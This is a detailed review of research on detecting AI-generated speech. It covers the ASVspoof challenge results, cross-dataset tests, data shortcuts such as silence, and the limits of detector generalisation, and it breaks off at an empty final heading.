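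Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) explain in *ASVspoof 2015* that research groups had no common data, rules or measures before the first round, which made their detectors hard to compare. The organisers provided real speech from 106 people and fakes from text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Todisco, Delgado and Evans (2016) write in *A New Feature for Automatic Speaker Verification Anti-Spoofing* that the results were promising, but detectors still struggled with unforeseen attacks. One team's detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.29 percent on the development set and 3.26 percent on the final test.

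The 2017 round covered only replays, in which an attacker records someone and plays the recording to a voice-login system. Replays contain no AI speech, so the replay results from this and later rounds matter for the security of voice logins but don't show how well detectors recognise AI speech.

The EER was the main measure in the first two rounds. Since 2019 the organisers have ranked most tasks by measures that weight errors by how serious they are, with the EER as a secondary measure. The table summarises all five rounds and gives scores from 2019 on, when fakes made by neural networks first appeared.

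| Round and task | Real speech | What detectors had to catch | New in the final test | Lowest EER | Best baseline EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | VCTK | Text-to-speech and voice conversion | Some attacks | – | – |
| 2017 | RedDots | Replays | Some attacks | – | – |
| 2019, synthesis | VCTK | Fakes from 13 systems | 11 of the 13 systems | 0.22% | 8.09% |
| 2019, replay | VCTK | Simulated replays | Room and loudspeaker details | 0.39% | 11.04% |
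| 2021, phone lines | VCTK | Fakes from the same 13 systems | 11 of the 13 systems, phone lines | 1.32% | 9.26% |
| 2021, replay | VCTK | Replays in real rooms | Real rooms instead of simulated ones | 24.25% | 38.07% |
| 2021, deepfake | VCTK and two other collections | Fakes from over 100 systems | Most systems, two sources of real speech, compression | 15.64% | 22.38% |
| ASVspoof 5, closed | Audiobook readings | 16 attacks | All 16 attacks, compression | 8.61% | 29.12% |
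| ASVspoof 5, open | Audiobook readings | The same 16 attacks | The same | 2.59% | none |

### Why the best scores are not a trend

The lowest EERs rose sharply in 2021 and then partly recovered, mostly because the tests changed. For the phone-line task in 2021, the organisers reused the 13 synthesis systems from the 2019 test, sent the clips over internet and telephone lines, and let teams train only on clean speech. The lowest EER rose from 0.22 to 1.32 percent. The EERs of two simple baselines, run in both years with slightly different settings, rose from 8.09 to 19.30 percent and from 9.57 to 15.62 percent.

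The baiseline results also suggest that ASVspoof 5 was harder than the 2021 deepfake task. RawNet2, a neural network used as a baseline in both rounds, had an EER of 22.38 percent in the 2021 task and 36.04 percent in ASVspoof 5. It did worse in ASVspoof 5 even though that round's training and test clips came from the same collection of audiobooks.

The winning score can also be unrepresentative of the field. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists results from 48 teams on the synthesis task. The winner, which combined several detectors, had an EER of 0.22 percent. The second-placed team had 1.86 percent, and 25 teams were between 5 and 10 percent.

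After the 2021 challenge, other researchers kept working on its deepfake task. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of them reduced the EER on the same test from 15.64 to 2.85 percent. Unlike the original teams, these researchers could use models trained on outside speech, which the challenge rules had banned, and could read about where the original entries had failed.

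### The 2019 fakes and the people who heard them

The real speech for the 2019 round came from 107 people recorded in a nearly echo-free room. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes 17 systems that produced the fakes. Six of them made the fake clips for training and development. The final test used two of those six and 11 new ones.

One baseline was much less accurate on the new systems. Its EER rose from 0.43 percent on the development set to 9.57 percent on the final test. It made almost no errors on the two familiar systems but had an EER of 26.15 percent on A13, one of the new ones. Familiarity was not the only factor, because the other baseline had an EER of 13.94 percent on a familiar system and zero on a new one.

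The same paper reports a listening test with 1,145 people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. The researchers asked listeners to imagine working in a bank's call centre, and warned them that calling almost everything artificial would make real customers complain. In one task, listeners rated each clip from 1 (certainly a machine) to 10 (certainly a human). The warning may have made them readier to answer "human", but that matters less than in a yes-or-no test, because ratings give a whole ROC curve instead of one point.

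In the other task, listeners compared a caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer and rated how sure they were that the speaker was the same. Under the instructions, artificial speech counted as a different speaker. Barrington and colleagues did not give listeners this rule in their same-speaker test.

A text-to-speech system labelled A10 came closest to real speech. Its similarity ratings did not differ significantly from those for the real speakers (p = 0.81). Its ratings for sounding human did (p = 0.012), but Wang and colleagues called the difference marginal and concluded that the best synthetic speech was "perceptually indistinguishable from bona fide speech".

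A p-value of 0.012 would normally count as evidence that listeners heard a difference, but the difference must have been very small. The researchers had about 1,200 ratings of A10 and 27,000 of real speech by the people it imitated. With that many ratings, the p-value implies that a randomly chosen real clip would be rated above a randomly chosen A10 clip about 52 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 50.5 to 54 percent. (These figures are calculated from the p-value and treat the ratings as independent.)

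This is much better evidence of near-equality than a non-significant result from a small test. Its main weakness is that people use a ten-point scale differently, so pooling their ratings can obscure a difference that each of them hears.

Wang and colleagues wrote in their full report on ASVspoof 5 that listeners can no longer distinguish the best fakes from real speech, citing the Tacotron 2 study by Shen and colleagues. That study measured speech quality, and its listeners preferred the real recordings. The 2019 listening test would have supported the claim better.

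Most of the other 2019 fakes were easier to recognise. A11 differed from A10 only in using an older method to turn the predicted spectrogram into sound, and listeners caught it much more easily. They also easily recognised A13 and another voice conversion system, A17, although both were good at fooling the baseline detectors. Only A10 was hard for both people and the baselines.

### The jump in the 2021 deepfake task

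The deepfake task was new in 2021. To imitate recordings posted online, the organisers compressed the clips with common formats such as MP3. For six weeks, teams could submit scores for a set of practice clips up to three times a day and see their results. The lowest EER fell from 11.6 to 0.10 percent in that time, as Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2021*. Each team then had one attempt at the final test, where the lowest EER was 15.64 percent.

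Yamagishi and colleagues attributed the jump to overfitting, meaning teams had adapted their detectors too closely to the practice clips. A team that made three attempts every day would have had about 126 chances to do this. But the phone-line task had the same practice phase, and most teams there did only slightly worse on the final test.

All the real speech in the phone-line task came from VCTK, both in practice and in the final test. The practice clips for the deepfake task also came from VCTK, but the final test added real and fake speech from the 2018 and 2020 voice conversion challenges, with 26 new speakers.

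Liu and colleagues later recalculated the EERs for different combinations of real and fake clips. The table gives their results for the winning detector. The last column gives the EERs they got for uncompressed clips by using the proportion of silence in each clip as its score.

| Source of real clips | Source of fakes | Winner's EER | EER from silence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3% | 25.0% |
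| ASVspoof 2019 | The two voice conversion challenges | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| 2018 voice conversion challenge | All | 23.4% | 44.2% |
| 2020 voice conversion challenge | All | 17.0% | 51.1% |
| All | All | 15.6% | 37.6% |

The new fakes hardly affected the winning detector when the real speech came from the familiar source, but its errors rose sharply when the real speech came from a new one. The other leading detectors showed the same pattern, and they consistently gave the new real recordings lower scores than the old ones. With a threshold chosen on the practice clips, they would have rejected many genuine speakers because their recordings came from a different source.

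Silence probably explains part of this. The real clips from VCTK have long pauses at the beginning and end, which text-to-speech systems do not reproduce, so a detector can learn to treat silence as a sign of real speech. The real clips from the two voice conversion challenges contain less silence. The proportion of silence separates real VCTK clips from real clips of the 2018 challenge with an EER of only 11.9 percent.

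The test also included a hidden set of clips from which the organisers had cut the pauses. The ten best detectors did substantially worse on these, particularly when the fakes came from text-to-speech. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that silence alone could separate many real clips from fake ones.

But the winner must have learned other differences between real and fake clips besides silence. When all the clips came from the 2019 collection, its EER was 0.3 percent, while silence alone gave 25 percent. Some of those other differences may also have been peculiar to VCTK. Compression had only a modest effect, although the organisers had expected it to be a main difficulty.

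### ASVspoof 5

For the fifth round, in 2024, the organisers replaced VCTK with audiobook readings by 1,922 people, each recorded in their own room with their own equipment. Contributors from several research groups built the fakes, tested them against stand-in detectors and speaker verification software, and adjusted their systems to fool both. The organisers also removed the silence at the beginning and end of the test clips so detectors could no longer rely on it.

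The training, development and test sets have no speakers or attacks in common. The final test contains 16 attacks, but some are closely related to each other or to attacks in the development set. Four start with ToucanTTS, a text-to-speech system that also produced development clips. Another uses a different version of YourTTS from the one in the development set. If related attacks count as one, the test covers about nine systems. For a detector that caught all nine, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate across new systems would be about 28 percent, compared with 17 percent for 16 independent attacks.

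For seven of the attacks, the organisers further processed fake speech to mislead detectors or speaker verification software. This processing usually raised error rates, but by much less for detectors that used large pretrained models.

The 53 teams could enter under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, teams could train their detectors only on speech the organisers supplied. In the open condition, they could also use outside speech and pretrained models, as long as the data behind them shared no speakers or recordings with the final test.

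The closed condition makes comparisons fairer. If one team uses a model trained on far more speech than another's, nobody can tell whether its detector has a better design. A pretrained model may also have learned from the recordings that contributors used to make the fakes. But Wang and colleagues point out that real attackers and defenders will probably use the same public data, which makes the open condition more realistic.

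Pretrained speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM learn general patterns of speech from huge collections of recordings not labelled as real or fake. A team then trains such a model on labelled clips to tell the two apart. Because the model already represents speech well, the part that makes the final decision can be fairly simple.

Pretrained models made a large difference. The lowest EER was 8.61 percent in the closed condition and 2.59 percent in the open one. Different teams won the two conditions, so comparing each team's own results is more informative. Nine identifiable teams entered both conditions and used a pretrained model in the open one. All nine did better in the open condition, and their average EER fell from 22.1 to 5.7 percent. These averages are calculated from the scores that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. The team that won the open condition had an EER of 14.33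 percent in the closed one. Another team used no pretrained model in the open condition, and its EER was 9.18 percent in both.

Pretrained models may not account for the whole gain, since teams in the open condition could also train on additional fakes. The open winner averaged the scores of six detectors, so its result overstates what a user could expect from one. The best entry that used a single detector had an EER of 5.56 percent.

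Another reason for caution about these scores is that teams could submit up to four times a day during a 26-day practice phase and see their results on part of the final test set. In 2021, the practice clips for the deepfake task lacked the sources that later caused so many errors. Feedback from the ASVspoof 5 test set may have helped teams avoid a similar problem.

### Old and new attacks

The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was A19, which came from MaryTTS, an old concatenative system that builds sentences by joining short pieces of recorded speech. Attacks from two modern voice-cloning systems were the easiest. In the open condition, however, A19 was among the easiest attacks to detect.

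Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector that catches advanced fakes may still miss older ones. A likely reason is that all eight training attacks were neural text-to-speech systems, so detectors in the closed condition had no training examples of speech pieced together from recordings. The 2019 training clips included such a system, and one of the two baselines detected it without error in the final test. Pretrained models may have helped with A19 because they had learned enough about ordinary speech to detect the joins, but the results do not show what cues they used.

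In the open condition, the hardest attack was A28, a ready-made version of YourTTS that anyone could download. The better half of the entries had a median cost of 0.33 on this attack, where 0 is perfect and a detector that calls every clip real scores 1. The cost is the miss rate plus 1.90 times the false alarm rate, measured at the threshold that makes it lowest. At the EER threshold, where the two rates are equal, the cost is 2.90 times the EER, so a lowest cost of 0.33 implies an EER of at least 11 percent.

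Malinka and colleagues tested two forensic examiners, who caught almost all of the fully synthetic English sentences made with YourTTS. This resembles the 2019 result for A13 and A17, though the comparison is only rough because the examiners heard different clips.

A second track of ASVspoof 5 asked teams to build systems that both verify a speaker's identity and reject fakes. All the leading entries combined separate programs for the two jobs, and most used more detectors than speaker verification programs. Pretrained models again reduced errors considerably. A19 and A28 were again the hardest attacks in the closed and open conditions.

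### Whether speech from a neural codec is real

A codec compresses speech for storage or transmission and then restores it. MP3 does this by discarding details that people hardly notice. A neural codec reduces the speech to a compact code, and a neural network then regenerates the sound from that code. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 passed some of the real and fake test clips through a neural codec called Encodec, sometimes together with MP3.

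Encodec compression caused more errors than any other kind, including the codecs that reduce speech to telephone quality. In the closed condition, the winner's cost was 0.35 on Encodec clips, compared with 0.24 on the whole test, and the next best entry's cost on Encodec clips was 0.55. Pretrained models helped here too. In the open condition, the better half of the entries had a median cost of 0.26 on Encodec clips and less than 0.2 on the other kinds.

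Some participants asked whether real speech that has passed through such a codec still counts as real. ASVspoof 5 treats it as real because its definition of a fake requires text-to-speech or voice conversion. A good argument for this rule is that the codec is not meant to change who is speaking or what they say, and if a phone company adopted one, a detector that flagged its traces would reject every genuine caller.

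However, a neural network generates the codec's output, and it can leave traces like those of the vocoders in synthesis systems. Some text-to-speech systems convert text into a codec's code, then use the codec's own network to turn that code into sound. The last step in making a fake can then be the same as the last step in receiving a genuine call, so a detector that recognises only this step cannot tell a fake from a genuine call.

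Wang and colleagues leave the question open. They note that neural software for cleaning up recordings may leave similar traces, and they think the definition of fake speech will have to evolve. The best definition may depend on what the user wants to know. A journalist checking whether a politician really said something should count speech from a neural codec as real, but an archivist who needs an unaltered recording might not. A benchmark still needs one label for such clips, because the label determines whether flagging one is correct or a false alarm.

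The organisers plan further rounds, but their full report on ASVspoof 5 gives no date for the next one. They want to include more languages and recording conditions, because the real speech in ASVspoof 5 is still all English and nearly all read aloud. They also worry that the leading detectors have become too similar in design, and suggest that progress may depend as much on better training data as on new kinds of neural network.

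## How detectors fail on speech from other sources

Within each ASVspoof round, the real speech in the training and test clips has mostly come from the same collection, but a bank or newsroom receives recordings from anywhere. Researchers measure the effect of this difference with cross-dataset tests, in which they train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Error rates usually rise, often at least tripling, and some detectors do no better than guessing.

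### Celebrity clips from the internet

In-the-Wild, the collection of online celebrity recordings that Müller later used in the listening game, began as a test of this kind. For *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller, Czempin and colleagues cut up 219 audio and video files that were openly presented as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading Star Wars, then looked for real recordings of the same 58 people with similar background noise and emotion. The absurd content made the labels reliable, but it also means that many of the fakes were jokes rather than attempts to deceive.

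Müller and colleagues trained twelve types of detector on clips from ASVspoof 2019. RawGAT-ST did best on the ASVspoof 2019 test, with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.2 percent, but its EER on the celebrity clips was 37.2 percent. The lowest EER any of the twelve achieved on the celebrity clips was 33.9 percent. They describe the general deterioration as 200 to 1,000 percent, although RawGAT-ST's EER grew by more than that, about thirtyfold.

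Most versions of the detectors had EERs above 50 percent, which is worse than guessing. One reached 91 percent. Reversing its scores would have given an EER of 9 percent, so it could separate real and fake speech quite well. But whatever it had learned to treat as a sign of real speech was more common in the fakes.

More training data of the same kind barely helped. The researchers retrained their best detector on all of ASVspoof 2019, including the test set with its 11 additional synthesis systems, and the EER on the celebrity clips fell only from 33.9 to 33.1 percent. They think this is because all the ASVspoof 2019 clips are based on the same studio recordings, the VCTK collection.

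### The best detectors from ASVspoof 5

Those detectors are old, and none used a pretrained speech model. Wang and colleagues reran the four leading ASVspoof 5 detectors, which all used pretrained speech models and had more varied training speech. The table gives the lowest and highest EER among the four on samples from six test sets.

| Test clips | Lowest EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
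| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthesis | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone lines | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% | 14.7% |

Outside ASVspoof 5, the only EER below 10 percent was 6.85 percent, from a detector called T43 on the celebrity clips. But T43 also had the highest EERs on the 2019 clips and the 2021 phone-line clips. None of the four detectors was clearly the best overall.

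All four detectors made more than twice as many errors on the 2015 clips as on the ASVspoof 5 clips, even though speech synthesis was much cruder in 2015. On the 2019 clips, their EERs were 16 to 27 percent. The winner of the 2019 challenge had an EER of 0.22 percent on those clips, using older technology but training data from the same source as the test clips.

For their own, simpler detector, which they tested on 14 collections, Wang and colleagues compared different combinations of ASVspoof training sets. These are some of the EERs:

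| Test clips | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 12.3% | 10.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 19.6% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| Sonar | 19.2% | 33.0% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 25.6% |
| Codecfake | 36.5% | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.9% | 25.1% |
| All 14 collections pooled | 26.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% | 12.7% | 14.1% |

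When trained only on ASVspoof 5, this detector had an EER of 2.5 percent on the celebrity clips, lower than any of the four challenge leaders. Its EER was much higher on ASVspoof 5's own test set. On Codecfake, a collection built around neural codecs, its EER was 21.7 percent, so the result on the celebrity clips doesn't show that detectors now work on internet audio in general.

Adding training data had mixed effects. When the researchers added the 2015 clips to the ASVspoof 5 clips, the error rate fell by ten points on Sonar but rose by four on Codecfake. Training on all three sets gave a higher pooled EER than training on two.

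### Clips that people had flagged

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on media whose authenticity people had questioned. The material came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free service where journalists, and later anyone, could submit suspicious files. It includes 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages.

Three open-source detectors had areas under the ROC curve of 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on this audio, where guessing gives 0.5. On their original test data they had scored 0.99 or more. After the researchers trained them further on 60 percent of the new audio, they scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on the other 40 percent. The best commercial detector was right 89 percent of the time.

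The improvement shows that the detectors could learn to handle this material, but not that they would handle recordings from the following year, because both portions of the data came from the same period and sources. The commercial result is probably too favourable. When the labelling team could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this ties the labels to the detectors being tested.

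They also conclude that commercial detectors are less accurate than human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate to be at least 90 percent. That estimate is based on how rarely two members of the labelling team disagreed. The team could search for the original recording or read a fact-checker's article, while the detectors had only the audio.

Even after the extra training, the detectors were 18 percent less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes. People who make deepfakes often add music anyway. Accuracy was 35 percent lower on silent clips, but this is a poor measure of detection because the researchers had cut long recordings into four-second pieces, some of which contained no speech.

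The newest large test of this kind has the worst results. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 24,529 short clips of 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven social media platforms. All eleven detectors they tested had EERs between 40 and just over 50 percent. One had an EER of 0.45 percent on ASVspoof 2019 and 5.1 percent on In-the-Wild, but 40.5 percent on the new clips.

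These figures need some caution, because the real and fake clips are unevenly spread over the platforms. YouTube supplied a third of the real clips but only 8 percent of the fakes. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, supplied 1 percent of the real clips and 18 percent of the fakes. Ranking clips only by their platform's share of fakes would give an EER of about 32 percent, calculated from the published counts, which is lower than the EER of any of the eleven detectors.

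Each platform compresses sound differently, so a detector that gives low scores to audio with YouTube's compression will do very badly on this test, and one that gives low scores to audio with Douyin's will look better than it is. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if its uploader said it was AI-generated or if the speaker was clearly out of character, but a human impersonator can also make a speaker seem out of character.

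### Shortcuts in the data

Training rewards a detector for any method that separates the labelled clips, so it can learn a difference between real and fake clips that has nothing to do with synthesis. Researchers call this a shortcut. The best-known case in speech is the long pauses in VCTK recordings, which let detectors identify many real clips in ASVspoof 2019 and 2021.

A held-out test set may not expose a shortcut. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harder or Different?* that the silence cue worked on both the training and test clips in ASVspoof 2019 because they came from the same source.

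Shortcuts can also come from the way researchers save their files. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) tried to separate real videos from fake ones using only each file's size divided by the video's length. This ratio gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 on a collection of more than a million videos and 0.86 on FakeAVCeleb, a widely used smaller collection. File size was useless on a third collection. A likely explanation is that making a fake involves saving the video again with new settings, which change its size, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

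Speech detectors work on the decoded sound, so they would not have access to the file size. Astrid and Foteinopoulou did not test whether the differences in processing leave traces in that sound, but their result shows that cross-dataset testing can also miss a shortcut. A simple classifier that learned the relation between size and length on the larger collection did almost as well on FakeAVCeleb as one trained on FakeAVCeleb. If two research groups build their fakes in the same way, their datasets can share a flaw, and a detector that relies on it will seem to generalize.

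### Harder fakes or different ones

Errors could also rise on new data because synthesis has improved and leaves fainter traces, a problem that more powerful detectors might solve. If the new clips are no harder to detect but just different from the old ones, a more powerful detector trained on the old clips would not help much, and developers would do better to collect new examples.

Müller and colleagues separated these two explanations by training a second detector on the new data. Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. The increase in errors when a detector moves from its own dataset A to a new dataset B then splits into two parts:

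E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The first bracket measures hardness, which is how much worse detectors do on B than on A when each is trained on matching data. The second bracket measures difference, which is how much worse a detector does on B because it was trained on A instead of B. Suppose a detector trained on A has an EER of 2 percent on A and 30 percent on B, while a detector trained on B has an EER of 5 percent on B. Of the 28-point gap, 3 points come from hardness and 25 from difference.

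The researchers used ASVspoof 2019 as dataset A and trimmed the silence from both ends of all clips. Here are the results for a detector based on the pretrained model wav2vec 2.0, in percentage points:

| New test data | Gap | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, cut to a quarter of a second | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone lines | 11.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
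| In-the-Wild | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

The first row checks the method. A quarter of a second of speech contains less evidence than a whole sentence, so the task should be harder, and the formula's results reflect this. For RawNet2, an older design, hardness accounted for 30 of 33 points. On the new datasets, hardness was close to zero for nearly every detector. In-the-Wild clips were as easy as ASVspoof clips for detectors trained on In-the-Wild.

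This comparison has a weakness that affects In-the-Wild most. The researchers trained on 80 percent of each dataset and tested on the rest, and they do not report keeping clips from the same video, speaker or synthesis system together. The roughly 11,800 fake clips in In-the-Wild come from only 219 files, an average of about 54 per file. If clips from the same file were not kept together, nearly every fake test clip would have had dozens of clips from its file in the training set, and a detector could succeed by recognising that file's background noise or compression. This would make E(B→B) too low, so some hardness could be wrongly counted as "difference".

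The formula also defines "hardness" narrowly. If a new synthesis system leaves only faint traces, but a detector can learn them from labelled examples, the system counts as different, not hard. This distinction doesn't help a bank that encounters the system before anyone has collected examples.

Even so, other evidence supports the main conclusion. The top detectors in ASVspoof 5 made many errors on fakes from 2015 and 2019, which are not considered harder to detect than those from 2024. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) reports a similar finding for recordings that mix speech with other sounds, where either part can be fake. Every detector in that study caught fake sound effects more reliably than fake speech. Most of that gap came from one source of recordings that the detectors had not trained on, so it does not show that fake speech is harder to detect in general.

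### Pairing each fake with many kinds of real speech

Researchers testing detectors against new fakes tend to use many synthesis systems but one kind of real speech. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*. They tested every pairing of 164 synthesis systems with nine collections of real speech, including audiobooks, interviews and office meetings.

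For real collection k and synthesis system m, they look for the threshold at which the false alarm rate on k and the miss rate on m are closest, and average the two:

EER(k, m) = ½ [false alarm rate on k + miss rate on m]

This gives 9 × 164, or 1,476, separate EERs. To make them readable, they report two numbers for each kind of real speech, the average over all systems and the highest:

worst EER(k) = the largest EER(k, m) over all systems m

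The highest EER matters because an attacker can pick the system that a detector handles worst. Separate EERs also keep a large collection from outweighing a small one. In one example, the ideal threshold was −3.78 for one set of fakes and 1.95 for another. Pooling the two sets gave an ideal threshold of −3.67, which is close to the first set's threshold but far from the second's.

These are some results for the most accurate of the three detectors they tested:

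| Real speech | Average EER | Worst EER |
|---|---|---|
| VCTK | 1% | 31% |
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 3% | 43% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 7% | 73% |
| In-the-Wild | 8% | 65% |
| Interviews (FakeAVCeleb) | 12% | 75% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 14% | 90% |

The detector's performance depended heavily on the kind of real speech. It did by far the best on VCTK, which it had trained on, and worst on speech from a distant microphone. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' analysis of the 2021 deepfake task, where new real recordings caused many more errors than new fakes.

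But the worst figures are hard to interpret because the fake and real speech may also differ in recording quality. An EER of 90 percent means that the detector gave nearly all of one system's fakes higher scores than it gave most of the real meeting speech. The fakes in such a pair may be clean studio-style audio, while the real speech has crossed a room and picked up echo, so the detector may only be giving higher scores to cleaner sound. If the researchers had played the fakes in the same room and recorded them with the same microphone, the fakes might have scored lower. Kwok and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their figures do not separate failures to recognise synthesis from reactions to the recording.

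Whether a mismatch in recording quality between real and fake speech matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that screens calls will get real customers on bad microphones and fakes in perfect quality, so it needs a detector that works on both. A researcher who wants to know whether a synthesis system leaves detectable traces should first match the recording conditions of the real and fake speech.

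### Coverage debt

In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue that no amount of data collection will close these gaps. Speech varies by device, surroundings, codec, platform, speaking style, language, accent and synthesis tool. A detector that has to see n examples of every combination needs

n × devices × surroundings × codecs × platforms × styles × languages × accents × tools

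examples. With ten settings for each of the eight factors, there are 100 million combinations. At 100 four-second clips per combination, that comes to about 1,270 years of audio. One new codec adds another ten million combinations, while researchers can add data only a little at a time. Berisha and colleagues call the growing shortfall "coverage debt".

The multiplication is correct, but it implies failure only if a detector has to learn each combination separately. If a codec has roughly the same effect in every language, and a room has roughly the same effect with every codec, the detector could learn the 80 settings one at a time and combine them. Speech recognition programs also face an enormous number of combinations of devices, rooms and accents, and they work fairly well.

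Berisha and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that speech recognition can rely on stable structures in human language, whereas a detector depends on small artifacts of synthesis that change from one condition to the next, so little of what it learns carries over. Their argument rests on this premise, which cross-dataset results can test. If nothing carried over, detectors would do no better than chance on every new source.

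Detectors do not fail in most cases when their training data lacks the kind of speech being tested, but the gap makes failures hard to predict. The detector that Wang and colleagues trained on English audiobooks had an EER of 2.5 percent on celebrity clips from the internet, so much of what it learned must have carried over. On some of the other collections, its EER was above 20 percent. In the tests by Kwok and colleagues, the best detector was trained on studio speech and had not been trained on most of the combinations, yet its average EER across all of them was 8 percent.

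A detector with a low average error can still be easy to beat, because attackers look for weak spots. A scammer who phones a bank cannot choose the bank's phone system or the customer's language, but attackers can usually choose the synthesis tool and add music or noise.

Berisha and colleagues regrouped Kwok and colleagues' results by the year each set of fakes was released. Errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021 but much higher for those from 2024, especially when the real speech was conversational. They conclude that newer systems no longer leave the traces that detectors rely on. But the detector was trained on fakes from ASVspoof 2019, so the newest fakes were also the least like its training data. The four leading ASVspoof 5 detectors were trained on much newer fakes, and they performed poorly on the old ones. Errors may therefore have risen for the 2024 fakes more because they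 differed from the training data than because synthesis had improved.

They also argue that real and fake speech will increasingly overlap, so even the best possible detector will make some errors. This is true if there is any overlap, but the unavoidable error rate could be 0.01 percent or 20 percent. So far, detectors trained on the right data usually do very well, which suggests that overlap is not yet their main limitation.

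### What narrows the gap

Pretrained speech models can help detectors with speech from other sources. In *Harder or Different?*, the two detectors built on these models lost 30 and 31 points on In-the-Wild, while the two without them lost 41 and 78. Among the eleven detectors that Li and colleagues tested, two with pretrained models had EERs of 5 and 7 percent on In-the-Wild, while the five older designs all had EERs of at least 26 percent. That advantage disappeared on the clips from seven platforms.

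Realistic training data can help even more. Most datasets contain clean speech because text-to-speech systems have traditionally needed clean recordings to learn from, but detectors also need examples with noise and echo. For *SpoofCeleb*, Jung, Wu and colleagues (2024) cleaned up celebrity interviews just enough to train 23 synthesis systems on them. The real and fake clips therefore share the same speakers and similar recording conditions, which leaves detectors fewer shortcuts for telling them apart. On the SpoofCeleb test, the AASIST detector had an EER of 23.5 percent when trained on ASVspoof 2019 and 2.4 percent when trained on SpoofCeleb. For RawNet2, the EER fell from 58.8 to 1.1 percent.

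Those tests used new speakers and mostly new synthesis systems, but the training and test clips still came from one project. (The researchers also warn that their noise-removal software may have left traces in the real speech.) Li and colleagues provide a more independent check. They trained the same detector design on eight datasets in turn, with these EERs for four of them:

| Training data | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | Clips from seven platforms |
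|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 16.9% | 14.4% | 42.9% |
| SpoofCeleb | 20.8% | 3.6% | 27.7% |
| FSW, from four Chinese platforms | 49.5% | 48.0% | 36.8% |

Training on SpoofCeleb gave the lowest EER on the social media clips, though 27.7 percent is still far too high for most uses. It also made the detector much worse on ASVspoof 2019. Realistic training data is not enough by itself. FSW consists of real social media clips, yet a detector trained on it did no better than chance on English celebrity recordings (last row).

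The result for ASVspoof 5 is a reason not to read too much into any single dataset. One detector trained on it had an EER of 14.4 percent on In-the-Wild here, while another had 2.5 percent in the test by Wang and colleagues. Both used large pretrained models, but they differed in the classifier and the details of training, which changed the error rate almost sixfold.

Wang and colleagues argue for training detectors on uniform, controlled recordings and testing them on varied ones. When all the real speech in training is alike, they say, a detector is more likely to learn the traces of synthesis and less likely to learn differences between microphones or rooms. This is sensible as long as the fake speech is processed in the same way as the real speech. VCTK's recordings were very uniform, but detectors still learned to use the pauses in them to identify real speech, because the synthetic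 versions lacked those pauses.

In newer work on choosing training clips, researchers removed redundant or unreliable clips and matched or beat the results from the full dataset, including on new kinds of fakes. Adding synthetic English speech with foreign accents to the training data has also reduced errors on languages that a detector hasn't trained on.

### Differences between groups of speakers

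A detector can also be less accurate for some speakers than for others within a single dataset. For *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues trained 384 detectors on ASVspoof 5 clips with different proportions of women and men. For 31 of the 32 attacks, error rates were higher for whichever gender was less common in training. Earlier studies disagreed about whether detectors were worse for women or for men, and the researchers think this was because nobody had controlled the gender mix in the training data.

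Using equal numbers of male and female voices almost removed the gap for detectors that used spectrograms. Much of the gap remained for detectors that used the pretrained model WavLM, possibly because WavLM had already learned differences between male and female voices. The gaps averaged 1.3 percentage points of equal error rate (EER), which is small compared with the gaps between datasets. Some speakers may have appeared in both training and test clips, so the gaps could be different for new speakers.

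The researchers also tried six ways of adjusting the threshold. None changed the difference in EER, because the EER depends only on the order of the scores. A separate threshold for each group can still change how many women and men a detector wrongly rejects. In the team's earlier work with balanced training data, separate thresholds reduced the difference in false alarm rates by 54 to 75 percent. With unbalanced training data, a similar adjustment made the errors less equal overall.

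## Choosing the threshold before the answers are known

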